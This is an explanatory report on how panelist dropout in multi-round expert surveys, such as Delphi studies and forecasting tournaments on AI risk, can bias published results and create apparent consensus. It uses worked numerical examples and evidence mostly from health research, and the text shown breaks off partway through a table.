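# Panelist dropout in multi-round AI forecasting studies

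## What a multi-round panel is and how people leave it

Panelist dropout, or attrition, is the loss of people from a study that asks the same group for answers more than once. Researchers use such studies to collect expert forecasts about artificial intelligence, such as how likely a catastrophe is by 2030 or when a given capability will arrive. The final figures, which are usually the ones that reach the public, describe only the people who stayed, and their views may differ from those of the original panel.

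Much of the research on this problem comes from medicine, where one such method has been used more than in any other field since the 1980s. Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, warned that a study will overestimate consensus if the people who leave are those with minority opinions. Their evidence comes only from health studies, but the same logic applies to AI panels. How serious the problem is depends on the study's design and on exactly what the organisers lose when people leave.

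### Four ways to ask more than once

A Delphi study is a survey in which panelists answer separately over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s to improve social and technological forecasts. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Panelists answer a questionnaire and explain their answers. The organisers then send back an anonymous summary, ideally alongside each panelist's own earlier answers, and the panelists confirm or change their answers. Most studies stop after two or three rounds. The organisers repeat the questions because they expect panelists to reconsider after seeing how others answered and why, and anonymity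 lets panelists change position without losing face.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of this kind with 272 experts and 24 AI risks. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw comments from other panelists and histograms of the previous answers.

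In a policy Delphi, the organisers try to map the range of opinion on a question with no single right answer, rather than bring the panel to agreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used this variant in 2024 to study the future of European AI governance. Losing a dissenter does particular harm in such a study because it can remove a view the organisers set out to record.

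A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities over weeks or years and the organisers score or reward them. Participants revisit their forecasts because events can change the probabilities. Someone who gives a bill a 20% chance of passing by December should revise that number once the bill clears a committee. A long record of forecasts also lets the organisers see who is accurate. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was one such tournament.

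In a longitudinal panel, a fixed group of people answers surveys repeatedly over time. Panelists need not see one another's answers or compete. The purpose is to measure how each person's answers change. If the panel's typical date for an AI milestone moves three years earlier between two surveys, the organisers can check which panelists changed their forecasts and by how much. The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), launched in June 2025, is a longitudinal panel.

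Like a panel, a repeated cross-section runs a survey more than once, but the organisers draw a new sample each time. They can follow a population's opinion this way, and dropout cannot occur because no one is expected to return for a second round. However, they cannot follow individuals. When the average answer changes between two surveys, they cannot tell from the data alone whether people changed their minds or a different mix of people replied.

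Studies do not always fit one type. Ojanen and colleagues let new experts join in the second round and did not ask anyone to refine their first-round answers. They did this to widen the range of views, which is a defensible reason. But it made the second round partly a new survey of an overlapping group, so its losses are easy to misread, as the counts below show.

### What counts as dropout

From here on, dropout means the loss of people who answered at least one round and then stopped. Stayers are people who answered the final round under study, and leavers are people who answered only earlier rounds. In a study that is still running, the label "leaver" is provisional because someone who missed the latest survey may answer the next.

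When a panelist drops out, the organisers still have that person's earlier answers and can compare them with the remaining panelists' answers from the same round. They don't know how the person would have responded to later arguments or events. If they simply compare the round 1 average with the round 3 average, they are comparing two different groups of people.

Refusing the first invitation is different from dropping out. People who refuse give no forecasts, so the organisers can compare them with panelists only on outside information such as profession or country. Refusal can bias a panel from the beginning. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than the wider expert population. But this bias is present in every round, so it does not by itself make answers appear to shift between rounds. For analysis, people who accept but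 never answer round 1 can be grouped with those who refuse, because they also gave no forecasts.

A round-skipper misses one round and returns for a later one, leaving a gap in the middle of their record. In a Delphi study, the summary that the other panelists read before the next round omits the skipper's view. The skipper also has one fewer chance to reconsider. Khodyakov and colleagues advise organisers to decide whether people who missed a round may take part in later ones. If they may not, anyone who misses a round becomes a dropout by rule.

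Some panelists answer a round but leave questions blank. The number of respondents then differs from question to question, which a single headcount for the round doesn't show. The variation was trivial in the first round of the European governance study, where each question got 21 or 22 answers. It can be much larger when organisers plan for it. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate only the risks they knew about (apart from one question on overall concern), so the number of people behind each risk's results ranged from 34 to 163. Unplanned gaps may cause problems that these planned ones do not. Khodyakov and colleagues say that people also skip questions they find unclear or repetitive, and recommend reporting the number of answers to each question when panelists could skip.

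Effort decline is the hardest loss to detect, because the panelist stays in the study and the response rate does not change. The panelist just does less, for example by leaving forecasts unrevised or ignoring the discussion. The workload in some AI studies makes this a realistic worry. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a two-round study with nine cybersecurity experts. For one model of ransomware attacks alone, each expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates per round. Each set contained a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values and a confidence level, for a total of 200 numbers, and the experts also had to give rationales. An expert short of time in round 2 could leave the round 1 numbers unchanged.

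An unchanged answer may reflect a considered decision or no decision at all. In later rounds, Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to reduce the burden. This is sensible and probably helps people finish, but an expert who clicked through without reading would look the same in the data as one who weighed the other side and kept their answer. The equivalent in a tournament is a stale forecast, which may still count towards the group's probability months after the forecaster last looked at it.

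Fatigue can also push answers towards the group. Veugelers, Gaakeer and colleagues (2020) note in *Improving design choices in Delphi studies in medicine* that panelists who keep disagreeing with the majority may tire of discussing the same item and either move towards the average or drop out. Low effort can therefore make opinion look more stable than it is, if the easiest response is to keep the old answer, or make the panel look more agreed than it is, if the easiest response is to go along with the majority so that the study can end.

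### The denominator

Dropout rates vary widely between studies, partly because studies count dropout differently. In a hypothetical study, the organisers invite 200 people and 120 accept. Of these, 100 answer round 1, and 70 of those 100 answer round 3. Five of the 70 skipped round 2.

| Starting group | Size | Lost | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone invited | 200 | 130 did not answer round 3 | 65% |
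| Everyone who accepted | 120 | 50 did not answer round 3 | 42% |
| Round 1 respondents | 100 | 30 did not answer round 3 | 30% |
| Round 1 respondents | 100 | 35 did not answer every round | 35% |

All four rates are correct, but only the 30% measures dropout as defined above. The 65% includes 80 people who declined and 20 who accepted but never began, and the 35% includes five stayers who missed a round. An organiser who wants the study to look healthy can report that 70% of panelists stayed to the end, while a critic can point out that only about a third of the invited experts did.

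Gargon and colleagues reviewed 31 health Delphi studies that sought agreement on which outcomes clinical trials should measure. They could not compare first-round response rates because some studies divided by the number of people invited and others by the number who had agreed to take part. Instead, they compared response rates in the second round of voting, dividing by the number invited to that round. These rates ranged from 45% to 100% and were typically 80% or higher.

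That is compatible with the less encouraging remark by Khodyakov and colleagues that it is "not rare for half or more panelists to drop out", partly because losses accumulate over the rounds of a study. If 80% of the remaining panelists answer at each step and nobody returns after a miss, a three-round study keeps 64% of its first-round respondents and a four-round study about half. But Veugelers and colleagues kept all 20 of their emergency physicians through eight rounds, so heavy loss is not inevitable.

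In the AI risk study by Saeri and colleagues, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. This figure corresponds to the last row of the table, since the other 58 may include people who missed a single round as well as people who left for good. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The team also recruited through a public form and professional networks, but it didn't know how many people saw those calls and didn't respond.

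Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Ten of the original 22 (45%) had therefore dropped out, though the headcount fell by only 14% because seven newcomers joined. The paper's table correctly gives the share of returning respondents as 63%, which is 12 of the 19 people in the second round. Those 12 are 55% of the people who started. Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic difference between the ratings of returning and new respondents. That is mildly reassuring about the newcomers, but the comparison leaves out the ten who left, whose views could be compared only through their first-round answers.

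### Median, interquartile range and consensus rule

This report often refers to the median, which is the middle answer when all answers are sorted, and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers. The interquartile range runs from the point below which a quarter of the answers lie to the point above which a quarter lie.

Suppose eleven panelists give these probabilities for some event: 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 60%. The median is 5% and the interquartile range is 2% to 10%. The mean is about 12% because the two highest answers raise it. If the panelist who answered 60% changed to 95%, the mean would rise to about 15%, but the median and interquartile range would stay the same. Khodyakov and colleagues consider means suitable for questions about likelihood, but the median is more stable when a few answers are very high and many are low.

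A consensus rule is the numerical threshold at which a study declares agreement. Veugelers and colleagues set theirs at 70%, or 14 of their 20 physicians, and reopened a settled item if two panelists made similar requests with reasons. Saeri and colleagues used a stricter rule for their five-point ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of answers had to lie within one point of the median, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. They set no threshold for the probabilities that experts gave to different levels of harm, because they considered standard thresholds unsuitable for such distributions.

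There is no standard rule for defining consensus, and the choice of rule can determine whether a study finds it. When Khodyakov and colleagues tested five broad types of consensus measure, the results ranged from agreement on almost every question to agreement on none. They therefore urge researchers to choose the rule before collecting data. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reviewed 287 studies and found that 36% defined consensus in advance and 3% afterwards, while for the other 61% the timing was unclear or unreported. An earlier review, *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, mentions a study that used a higher threshold for agreement in the second round than in the first.

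## Who drops out of Delphi studies, and whether their views differ

Organisers can't know whether a lost panelist's answer would have moved the median or carried a question past the consensus threshold, because they never receive it. They can still ask why people left. Statisticians sort the possible reasons into three kinds, and the kind determines whether the remaining answers are misleading and whether anyone can correct them.

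### Three kinds of loss

Suppose some members of an AI forecasting panel answer round 1 and then drop out. The organisers have data on every panelist, such as their profession, the time they spent on round 1 and their round 1 forecasts. Each panelist also has a current view, meaning the forecast they would give in the final round if they took part.

Answers are *missing completely at random* if everyone has the same chance of staying, whatever their recorded facts and current view:

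P(stay | facts, view) = P(stay)

Dropout would be random if, for example, a software fault deleted ten random email addresses and those panelists never received the round 2 invitation. The smaller panel would make the results noisier but would not bias them. Real accidents are rarely this random. A spam filter that blocked the invitation at one AI company, for instance, would remove only that company's staff.

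Answers are *missing at random* if the chance of staying varies between people, but only with the recorded facts:

P(stay | facts, view) = P(stay | facts)

The name is confusing, because the loss is random only among people with the same recorded facts. For example, a panel might have 50 AI safety researchers, who put the probability of some catastrophe at 10% on average, and 50 economists, who put it at 2%, so the panel's average is 6%. Round 2 falls in a busy teaching term, and 45 safety researchers but only 25 economists answer it. Even if the people who drop out of each profession's group had the same average forecast as those who stay, and nobody changes a forecast, the panel's average rises to about 7.1%. The organisers can bring it back to 6% by giving each profession its original weight.

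Answers are *missing not at random* if the chance of staying depends on the current view even among people with the same recorded facts:

P(stay | facts, view) ≠ P(stay | facts)

Suppose the 25 economists who left had also averaged 2% in round 1, but then read something that persuaded them the risk was close to zero and lost interest in the survey. With their new views included, the panel's average would be about 5.5%, but weighting by profession would still give 6%. Weighting by round 1 forecast would not correct the error either, because nothing in the records distinguishes the economists who left from those who stayed.

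Organisers can sometimes adjust for dropout that depends on round 1 forecasts. If panelists who answered 60% leave more often than panelists who answered 5%, a simple average of the remaining panelists' forecasts will be too low. But the organisers know who answered 60%, and if some of those people stayed and still resemble the ones who left, the organisers can use their later answers to estimate the missing ones. Statisticians call the missing answers in this case "missing at random".

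Dropout can also bias results when nobody leaves because of their forecasts. Some people will drop out because they are not very engaged with the study. But a person who expects AI to transform the economy within five years may find a survey about it more absorbing than a person who thinks the technology is overhyped. If so, the panel will tend to lose sceptics disproportionately. The opposite could happen if the people with the shortest timelines work at AI companies and have the least free time. In either case, organisers who recorded a good measure of engagement, such as the time each person spent on round 1, can compare dropouts with equally engaged panelists who stayed. Without such a measure, the dropouts' later forecasts may be missing not at random.

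Comparing the round 1 answers of panelists who left and those who stayed is a useful but limited check. A clear difference shows that dropout was not completely at random. Dropout could still matter even if the answers were similar, because panelists may have changed their minds after round 1.

### The claim that people with extreme views leave

Researchers often repeat the claim that panelists with extreme or minority views are the most likely to drop out of a Delphi study. They usually cite M. J. Bardecki's paper from the early 1980s, *Participants' Response to the Delphi Method*. Later works cite it for claims that differ considerably in strength.

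*The COMET Handbook* (2017) is a guide to developing core outcome sets, the agreed lists of outcomes that all clinical trials of a condition should measure. It cites Bardecki for the possibility that panelists who learn from the feedback that they are in a minority "may be more likely to drop out", which would exaggerate the final consensus. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, cite him only for the observation that panelists tend to drop out after each round. They suggest that those who leave might be the worst panelists, in which case accuracy should improve, or just the busiest or most impatient. They call this an empirical question that still needs an answer, so they do not seem to have thought Bardecki had settled it.

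Neither passage gives the size of Bardecki's panel or the size of any difference between leavers and stayers. More recent papers, such as the one by Gargon and colleagues, repeat the warning without adding data. *Methodological Review on Delphi Technique* (Ciritel, Kodjamanova and colleagues, 2024) repeats it after reviewing ten articles on rare diseases, but doesn't compare leavers' opinions with stayers'. The idea is plausible, but the number of papers that mention it doesn't show how well it has been tested.

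Rowe and Wright's remark about the worst panelists also suggests that dropout can affect accuracy and representativeness differently. If the least informed members of an AI panel leave, the remaining forecasts may become more accurate, but they would still misrepresent what the original panel thought. Someone who wants the best available probability might welcome the loss, but someone who wants to know how far AI experts disagree should not.

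### Comparing leavers with stayers

The direct test is to compare the round 1 answers of people who later left with those of people who stayed. According to *The COMET Handbook*, only one core-outcome-set study had done this by 2017, Harman and colleagues' 2015 study of glue ear in children with cleft palate. They calculated each participant's average round 1 score across all outcomes, then plotted the averages of those who completed round 2 against those of participants who did not.

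The handbook explains how to read such a plot using two invented groups. In the first, the leavers' averages lie well inside the range of the stayers' averages, so attrition is unlikely to have distorted the results. In the second, the leavers had given lower scores, so the final round would overstate both how important the outcomes are and how much people agree about them. *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies*, a Delphi study that produced a reporting guideline for research on genes and drug response, used the same kind of plot for each stakeholder group. Its researchers judged the plots by eye rather than with a statistical test.

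An average across all questions can hide disagreement, as the handbook acknowledges. In an AI study, one panelist might give a high probability to a major cyberattack and a low one to mass unemployment, while another does the reverse, and their averages could be identical. If all the panelists like the first dropped out and all those like the second stayed, the plot would show no difference between the two groups, but the results for both questions would be wrong.

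Researchers can instead compare the groups question by question. *Core outcomes in neonatology*, which developed a core outcome set for research on newborn babies, used a rank-based test to compare the scores of people who took part only in round 1 with those of people who contributed to every round. Dozens of such tests will produce some differences by luck, so the study applied a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. For any outcome on which the groups differed, the study then checked whether the difference would have changed the outcome's status as "core" under its consensus rule.

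That last step is worth copying in AI studies, because a statistically significant difference between leavers and stayers may be too small to alter any conclusion. Organisers can check by calculating the round 1 result with and without the leavers. However, people who answered two rounds and then left belong to neither group in this design. *The COMET Handbook* advises researchers to repeat the comparison at each round, which means also comparing the round 2 scores of people who did and did not complete round 3.

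The most informative result here comes from *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, a two-round study of standards for treating young people with serious emotional disorders. The researchers invited 150 people, and 74 rated at least one of two sets of standards in round 1. Only 38 of the 74 (51%) returned complete surveys in round 2. For both sets of standards, their round 1 ratings did not differ significantly from those of the people who did not complete round 2, after a Bonferroni correction.

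Nearly half the panel dropped out, but their ratings of the standards were not detectably different from those of the panelists who stayed. This suggests that heavy dropout is not always selective. However, this is only one study, and its panelists judged standards of care rather than the likelihood of uncertain events. AI forecasts of the same event can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, which leaves much more room for differences between those who leave and those who stay.

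Health researchers now often plan ahead to compare dropouts with the participants who stay. *Core outcome research measures in anal cancer (CORMAC)*, a 2017 protocol, gives each participant a unique number so that the team can tell who left and whether their views appeared different. An AI forecasting study that promises anonymity needs a similar code, because researchers can't make this comparison without linking each panelist's answers across rounds.

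*Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, a 2025 protocol for a study on physical restraint in intensive care, commits its team to comparing the characteristics of people who complete the survey with those of people who do not. It raises a reasonable concern that clinicians, researchers and patient representatives will drop out at different rates, but comparing characteristics may not show whether the people who left held different views. An AI panel, for example, could lose the same share of academics and company staff while losing most of the sceptics in both groups.

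The same protocol treats attrition of up to 20% as generally acceptable, and *The COMET Handbook* similarly regards a response rate of around 80% in each stakeholder group as satisfactory in most situations. These rules of thumb consider only how many panelists drop out, so a study that meets them can still be biased if most of the missing 20% held the same opinion.

### What a small comparison can miss

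"No significant difference" may mean that leavers and stayers held similar views, or that the study had too few people to tell. Take an AI panel of 50 in which 10 people leave and 40 stay. The organisers compare the two groups' average round 1 forecasts for the year in which AI reaches some milestone. The uncertainty in that comparison depends on the standard deviation, which measures how far individual forecasts typically lie from the average, and on the size of both groups:

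standard error = standard deviation × √(1/10 + 1/40) ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

Having 40 stayers does little to offset the imprecision of having only 10 leavers. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the true difference needs to be about one standard deviation for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the standard deviation is 10 years, that is a difference of about a decade in when the two groups expect the milestone. The test would miss a true difference of five years about 70% of the time. Even if the two sample averages were equal, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about seven years earlier to seven years later.

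A difference that goes undetected matters more when more people leave. The gap between the stayers' average and the whole panel's average in round 1 is:

share who left × (stayers' average − leavers' average)

If 10 of 50 panelists leave, an undetected difference of 10 years between leavers and stayers would shift the average by two years. If half the panel left, the same difference would shift it by five. The table applies this reasoning to the 10 leavers and 40 stayers above, to the home-based treatment study and to the AI risk study by Saeri and colleagues. The calculations assume roughly bell-shaped answers with the same spread in both groups. Both results columns are in standard deviations.

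| Comparison | Significance threshold | Difference with an 80% chance of detection | Shift in the average from that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 leavers, 40 stayers | 5% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 36 leavers, 38 stayers | 5% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 36 leavers, 38 stayers | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 58 non-completers, 214 completers | 5% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The 0.1% row is there because the home-based treatment study appears to have used a threshold of about that size after its correction. If so, its null result can confidently rule out only very large differences, and a moderate difference could have noticeably moved the average. The correction reduces false positives but also makes a real bias easier to miss. Reporting the estimated difference with its confidence interval would be more useful, because it would show how large a bias is still consistent with the data.

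Using averages to test the claim about extreme views has another problem, because that claim concerns distance from the group in either direction. Suppose five of the ten leavers had forecast 2028 and the other five 2060, while the stayers clustered around 2044. Both groups would average 2044, so comparing the averages would show no difference, even though every leaver was far from the group. A better test would measure how far each panelist's round 1 answer was from the round 1 median and check whether the leavers were further away. The plots that Harman and colleagues introduced come closer to this because they show whether the leavers are at the edges, but only for scores averaged over all questions.

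### Outliers or busy people

Panelists may drop out because their views are far from the group's or because they are busy. These explanations are easily confused because both predict a smaller panel, but they differ on which panelists will leave. If disagreement drives people out, distance from the median should predict leaving among panelists with the same workload and interest in the subject. If the burden of the study drives them out, longer questionnaires should lose more people, and distance from the median should not help predict who leaves after accounting for workload and engagement.

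People who drop out of Delphi studies usually don't explain why. Twelve people invited to the home-based treatment study said they lacked expertise in the subject, but they declined at the outset, so they were not dropouts. *The COMET Handbook* lists likely causes of loss between rounds: holidays, a questionnaire that panelists already know to be long, a long gap between the first and last rounds, changes of job, fading interest and the way the organisers recruited people. It mentions disagreement with the majority separately, as a possible source of bias. The list is based on experience with such studies rather than a survey of people who dropped out.

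Gargon and colleagues provide the best numbers on workload, from a comparison of response rates across the studies they reviewed. Second-round questionnaires had between 8 and 148 items. Every 10 additional items were associated with a response rate 1.4 percentage points lower, or about 20 points between the shortest questionnaire and the longest. Larger panels also had lower response rates, by about 4 points for every 50 additional members. Response rates did not differ detectably between single-discipline and mixed panels, or between national and international ones.

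The researchers expected studies with more rounds to lose more people, but found no such association. However, they measured response only in the second round of voting, before people in three-round and four-round studies had reached the later rounds, so the result does not show that additional rounds don't increase dropout.

The result for panel size may reflect weaker personal ties in larger panels rather than size itself. Organisers of smaller panels tended to contact people directly, while larger panels often recruited through a website or a professional organisation. Two studies in *The COMET Handbook* fit this explanation, but they are too small to be strong evidence. One approached fewer than 10 known experts and lost nobody, while the other invited researchers who had published trials and lost two of its 12 participants (17%).

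These comparisons are between studies, and studies with long questionnaires may differ from the rest in other ways. There is some experimental evidence that the questionnaire itself affects whether people respond. Gargon and colleagues describe a trial by Brookes and colleagues, who randomly varied the order of items within a Delphi survey. The order affected response rates, and health professionals seemed less motivated to respond when the clinical items came first. Because the order was random, differences in participants' prior opinions are unlikely to explain this result.

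The burden of reading other panelists' reasons does not seem to put people off. *Delphi with feedback of rationales* (Belton, Wright and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence, in groups of up to 19 people, that it overloaded panelists or made them lose interest. The study examined how people experienced the process rather than whether they later left, and an AI panel with hundreds of members could generate far more text.

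Veugelers and colleagues had no dropouts, but they recorded how long each physician took to reply. Delays came mostly from starting late. Once the physicians opened a questionnaire, they nearly always finished it the same day, and a reminder often produced a quick response. The delays seem to reflect competing demands on their time more than reluctance to face the majority, at least in this panel, whose members all had personal contact with the lead researcher.

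*The COMET Handbook* describes panelists dropping out because feedback shows them that they are in a minority. In many online Delphi studies, panelists see the group's answers inside the round 2 questionnaire, so the feedback cannot have driven away someone who never opens it. That person may still know that their views are unusual, as a prominent sceptic of AI risk surely would. But the handbook's explanation applies mainly to people who open round 2 and abandon it, or who complete it and do not return for round 3. Organisers can identify both groups from the survey software's records.

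The evidence that busy people drop out is therefore stronger than the evidence that outliers do, though it is mostly indirect. Researchers have linked response to the length and order of questionnaires, but the studies described here did not measure how busy each panelist was. The claim about outliers rests on a reasonable mechanism and an old paper that later authors cite in different ways, and the one null result is too imprecise to refute it. All this evidence comes from outside AI forecasting, and nearly all of it from health research. Dissenters on AI panels may have stronger reasons to leave, since a panelist who rejects the premise of a question about AI catastrophe has more to object to than a surgeon who would rank one outcome slightly lower.

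Some study designs also give outliers more work than other panelists. In the classical Delphi method, as Rowe and Wright describe it, organisers may ask panelists whose estimates fall outside the middle half of the group's answers to explain why they disagree with the majority, while the rest do not have to write anything. An AI expert who gives unusual answers to 20 questions could face 20 requests for a justification, and might leave because of the work even if they do not mind being in a minority. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking every panelist for reasons, because people with similar forecasts may hold them for different reasons. This would also spread the work evenly, but it would make the questionnaire longer for everyone.

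## How dropout can look like agreement

A panel can look more united at the end of a study than at the start even if nobody has changed their mind. Linstone and Turoff warned of this in *The Delphi Method* (1975), several years before Bardecki's paper. They list ignoring disagreements among the common reasons Delphi studies fail, because "discouraged dissenters drop out and an artificial consensus is generated". They offered this as practical advice and gave no data on who had left.

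### An example with twelve panelists

Suppose 12 panelists estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Their round 1 answers are:

1, 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 15, 30, 50 and 60%

The two lowest and the two highest then leave. The other eight repeat their answers in the final round.

| | All 12 in round 1 | 8 stayers in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 17% | 11.5% |
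| Interquartile range | 19 points (3.5% to 22.5%) | 7 points (6.5% to 13.5%) |
| Answers within 5 points of the median | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

The interquartile range here runs from the median of the lower half of the answers to the median of the upper half. Many statistics programs interpolate between answers instead, which would give an equally steep fall, from 14.5 points to 5.5.

Someone who saw only the medians and interquartile ranges would probably conclude that the panel had settled on about 10%, even though none of the six people who answered in both the first and final rounds changed their answer. If the study's consensus rule required 70% of answers to lie within five points of the median, the panel would fail in round 1 and pass in the final round.

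The median stays the same because equal numbers of panelists left from each end, but the mean falls because the two highest answers are gone. A newspaper that reported the mean could say that experts had become less worried about AI, when the two most worried experts had stopped answering.

### How far the mean moves

Give each panelist a 1 if they stayed and a 0 if they left. The stayers' round 1 mean then differs from the whole panel's by:

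shift in the mean = covariance of staying and forecast ÷ share who stayed

The covariance measures whether people with higher forecasts were more likely to stay (positive) or to leave (negative). It equals the sum of the stayers' forecasts divided by the total number of panelists, minus the share who stayed times the average forecast. In the example, the stayers' forecasts add up to 92, so the first term is 92 ÷ 12, or about 7.67. The share who stayed is 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.667, and the average forecast is 17.

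covariance = 7.67 − 0.667 × 17 ≈ −3.67

shift in the mean = −3.67 ÷ 0.667 ≈ −5.5 points

This matches the fall from 17% to 11.5%. The earlier formula also gives this result when it multiplies the share who left by the difference between the stayers' and leavers' averages. The four leavers were a third of the panel and averaged 28%, so the change is ⅓ × (11.5 − 28) = −5.5 percentage points.

The covariance form shows that dropout doesn't change the mean whenever staying is uncorrelated with the forecast, however many people leave, but the spread can still change. If the panelists at 2%, 5% and 60% and one of the two at 1% had left instead, the covariance would be zero and the mean would stay at 17%, while the interquartile range would fall from 19 points to 13.5.

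*Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) examines the same problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. In February 2008 the bank announced that its forecasters had cut their projection of US growth for the current quarter from 2.2% to 0.7%. The previous survey had 48 participants and the new one had 50, but only 42 people answered both. Much of the cut was probably real, because the economy was weakening, but Engelberg and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell from the published averages how much of it came from the change in membership.

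They recommend following individual forecasters or, if researchers want a single trend line, using a smaller panel whose members stay the same. That can be hard over a long period. When the survey's staff looked for forecasters who had answered every round from early 1999 to mid-2004, they found none.

### Splitting the fall in spread

Organisers who can link each person's answers across rounds can divide a fall in spread into two parts:

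composition = round 1 spread of everyone − round 1 spread of stayers

revision = round 1 spread of stayers − final-round spread of stayers

Composition and revision add up to the total fall. In the example, composition accounts for 19 − 7 = 12 points and revision for 7 − 7 = 0.

Now suppose that two of the eight stayers revise their forecasts, one from 5% to 8% and the other from 15% to 12%. The final interquartile range is 4 points, down from 19. Dropout accounts for 12 points of that fall and revision for 3, so someone who compared only the published ranges would overestimate the panelists' convergence by a factor of five.

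The composition part of the calculation has to use round 1 answers, because panelists who left have no final-round answers. Organisers also have to exclude anyone who joined after round 1. In a small panel, one person's departure can change the interquartile range a lot, so repeating the calculation with another measure, such as the standard deviation, is useful. In the original example, where nobody revises, the standard deviation falls from 18.7 points to 7.9.

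Few Delphi studies report anything like this. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, a protocol for a study on handling clinical trial data, comes close. Its team plans to see whether the chosen items would change if it counted only the people who answered round 1, only those who answered round 2, or only those who answered both.

### When is the agreement an artefact?

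A critic who dismisses a panel's agreement as an artefact of dropout is relying on three premises:

1. The spread of answers fell.
2. The leavers were outliers.
3. The leavers would not have moved inward if they had stayed.

If all three are true, the published figures overstate how far the original panel came to agree. But a critic can often establish only one or two.

Dropout can also increase the spread. If the four panelists at 8%, 10%, 10% and 12% had left, perhaps because people with moderate views were the least engaged, the median would still be 10%, but the interquartile range would roughly double from 19 points to 38.5. If the remaining eight then discussed the question and narrowed their interquartile range to 19 points, the published figures would show no change in spread, even though the stayers had roughly halved their disagreement. So a panel that does not appear to converge,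 as in the XPT, may still contain people who moved closer together.

The four leavers in the main example were outliers, on average 27 points from the round 1 median, compared with about 5 for the stayers. But losing outliers does not always reduce the spread. If only the two panelists at 1% had left, the interquartile range would have risen from 19 points to 22, because both quartiles would have moved up, the upper one by more. If only the panelists at 50% and 60% had left, the range would have fallen to 10 points.

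Who counts as an outlier also depends on the scale. The panelist at 30% is 20 points from the 10% median, while those at 1% are only 9 points from it. In ratios, those at 1% are further away, because 30% is three times the median and 1% is a tenth of it. Ratios are often the better measure for small probabilities, since a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance may call for very different policies. Organisers should choose the scale before they look at who left.

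Organisers cannot observe whether the leavers would have moved inward if they had stayed, and this can make a large difference to how much of the fall is due to dropout. Suppose that the four leavers had stayed and moved from 1%, 1%, 50% and 60% to 5%, 5%, 20% and 25%, while everyone else kept their answers. The full panel's interquartile range would have fallen by 6.5 points to 12.5, so dropout would be responsible for only the other 5.5 points of the observed fall. The composition part of the split would still be 12 points, because it compares round 1 answers only. It measures how much the change in membership contributed to the published fall, not how far the final result is from what the full panel would have said.

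Panelists' forecasts normally move somewhat closer together during a Delphi study. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) reported that in most of RAND's experiments a wide initial spread shrank steadily from round to round. By contrast, Engelberg and colleagues found that economic forecasters who expected high inflation in one edition of a survey tended to expect it in other editions too, although that survey does not ask them to reconsider in light of the group's answers.

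A small health study provides rare evidence of what missing dissenters thought later. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, asked 12 students of nursing, occupational therapy and physiotherapy to judge statements about teamwork over three rounds. In round 1, seven of the 12 agreed with one statement. Two students missed round 2, and seven of the remaining 10 agreed. Both absentees came back for round 3 and disagreed, so the count was again seven out of 12. Under a 70% rule, the panel would have reached consensus in round 2 and lost it in round 3, even though the number in favour stayed at seven.

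Holey and colleagues say that the two missing replies gave "a misleading bias towards agreement". The students had skipped a round rather than dropped out, which is why their views are known. But missing panelists cannot explain another large change in the same study. Five of the 12 students disagreed with a different statement in round 1, and none of the same 12 did in round 3. The researchers note that the statement was misunderstood at first, so clearing that up may explain part of the change.

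Organisers of an AI panel could look at outliers who stayed. If panelists who began at 30% or more barely moved over several rounds, outliers who left probably wouldn't have moved much either. The comparison is imperfect, because outliers who stay may be more open to persuasion than those who leave.

### Changes among people who stayed

Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, provide the most detailed evidence on revision. They examined three surveys in which patients and health professionals rated the importance of outcomes for cancer trials on a 1-to-9 scale. The protocol for one of these, the CORMAC survey on anal cancer, had predicted that the spread of scores would fall as the panel reached consensus.

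Most of the people who completed both rounds changed at least one score: 97% in the anal cancer survey, 84% in the gastric cancer survey and 92% in the prostate cancer survey. Many of these changes were large enough to matter. The scale had three bands (not important, important but not critical, and critically important), and 90%, 75% and 60% of participants respectively moved at least one outcome from one band to another. (The article's text gives 29% for gastric cancer, but its own count of 494 people out of 662 makes 75%.)

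In all three surveys, more outcomes reached consensus in round 2 than in round 1. The table excludes outcomes that the researchers added after round 1.

| Survey | Round 1 respondents | Lost before completing round 2 | Outcomes with consensus in round 1 | Outcomes with consensus in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal cancer | 182 | 19% | 12 | 13 |
| Gastric cancer | 952 | 30% | 11 | 13 |
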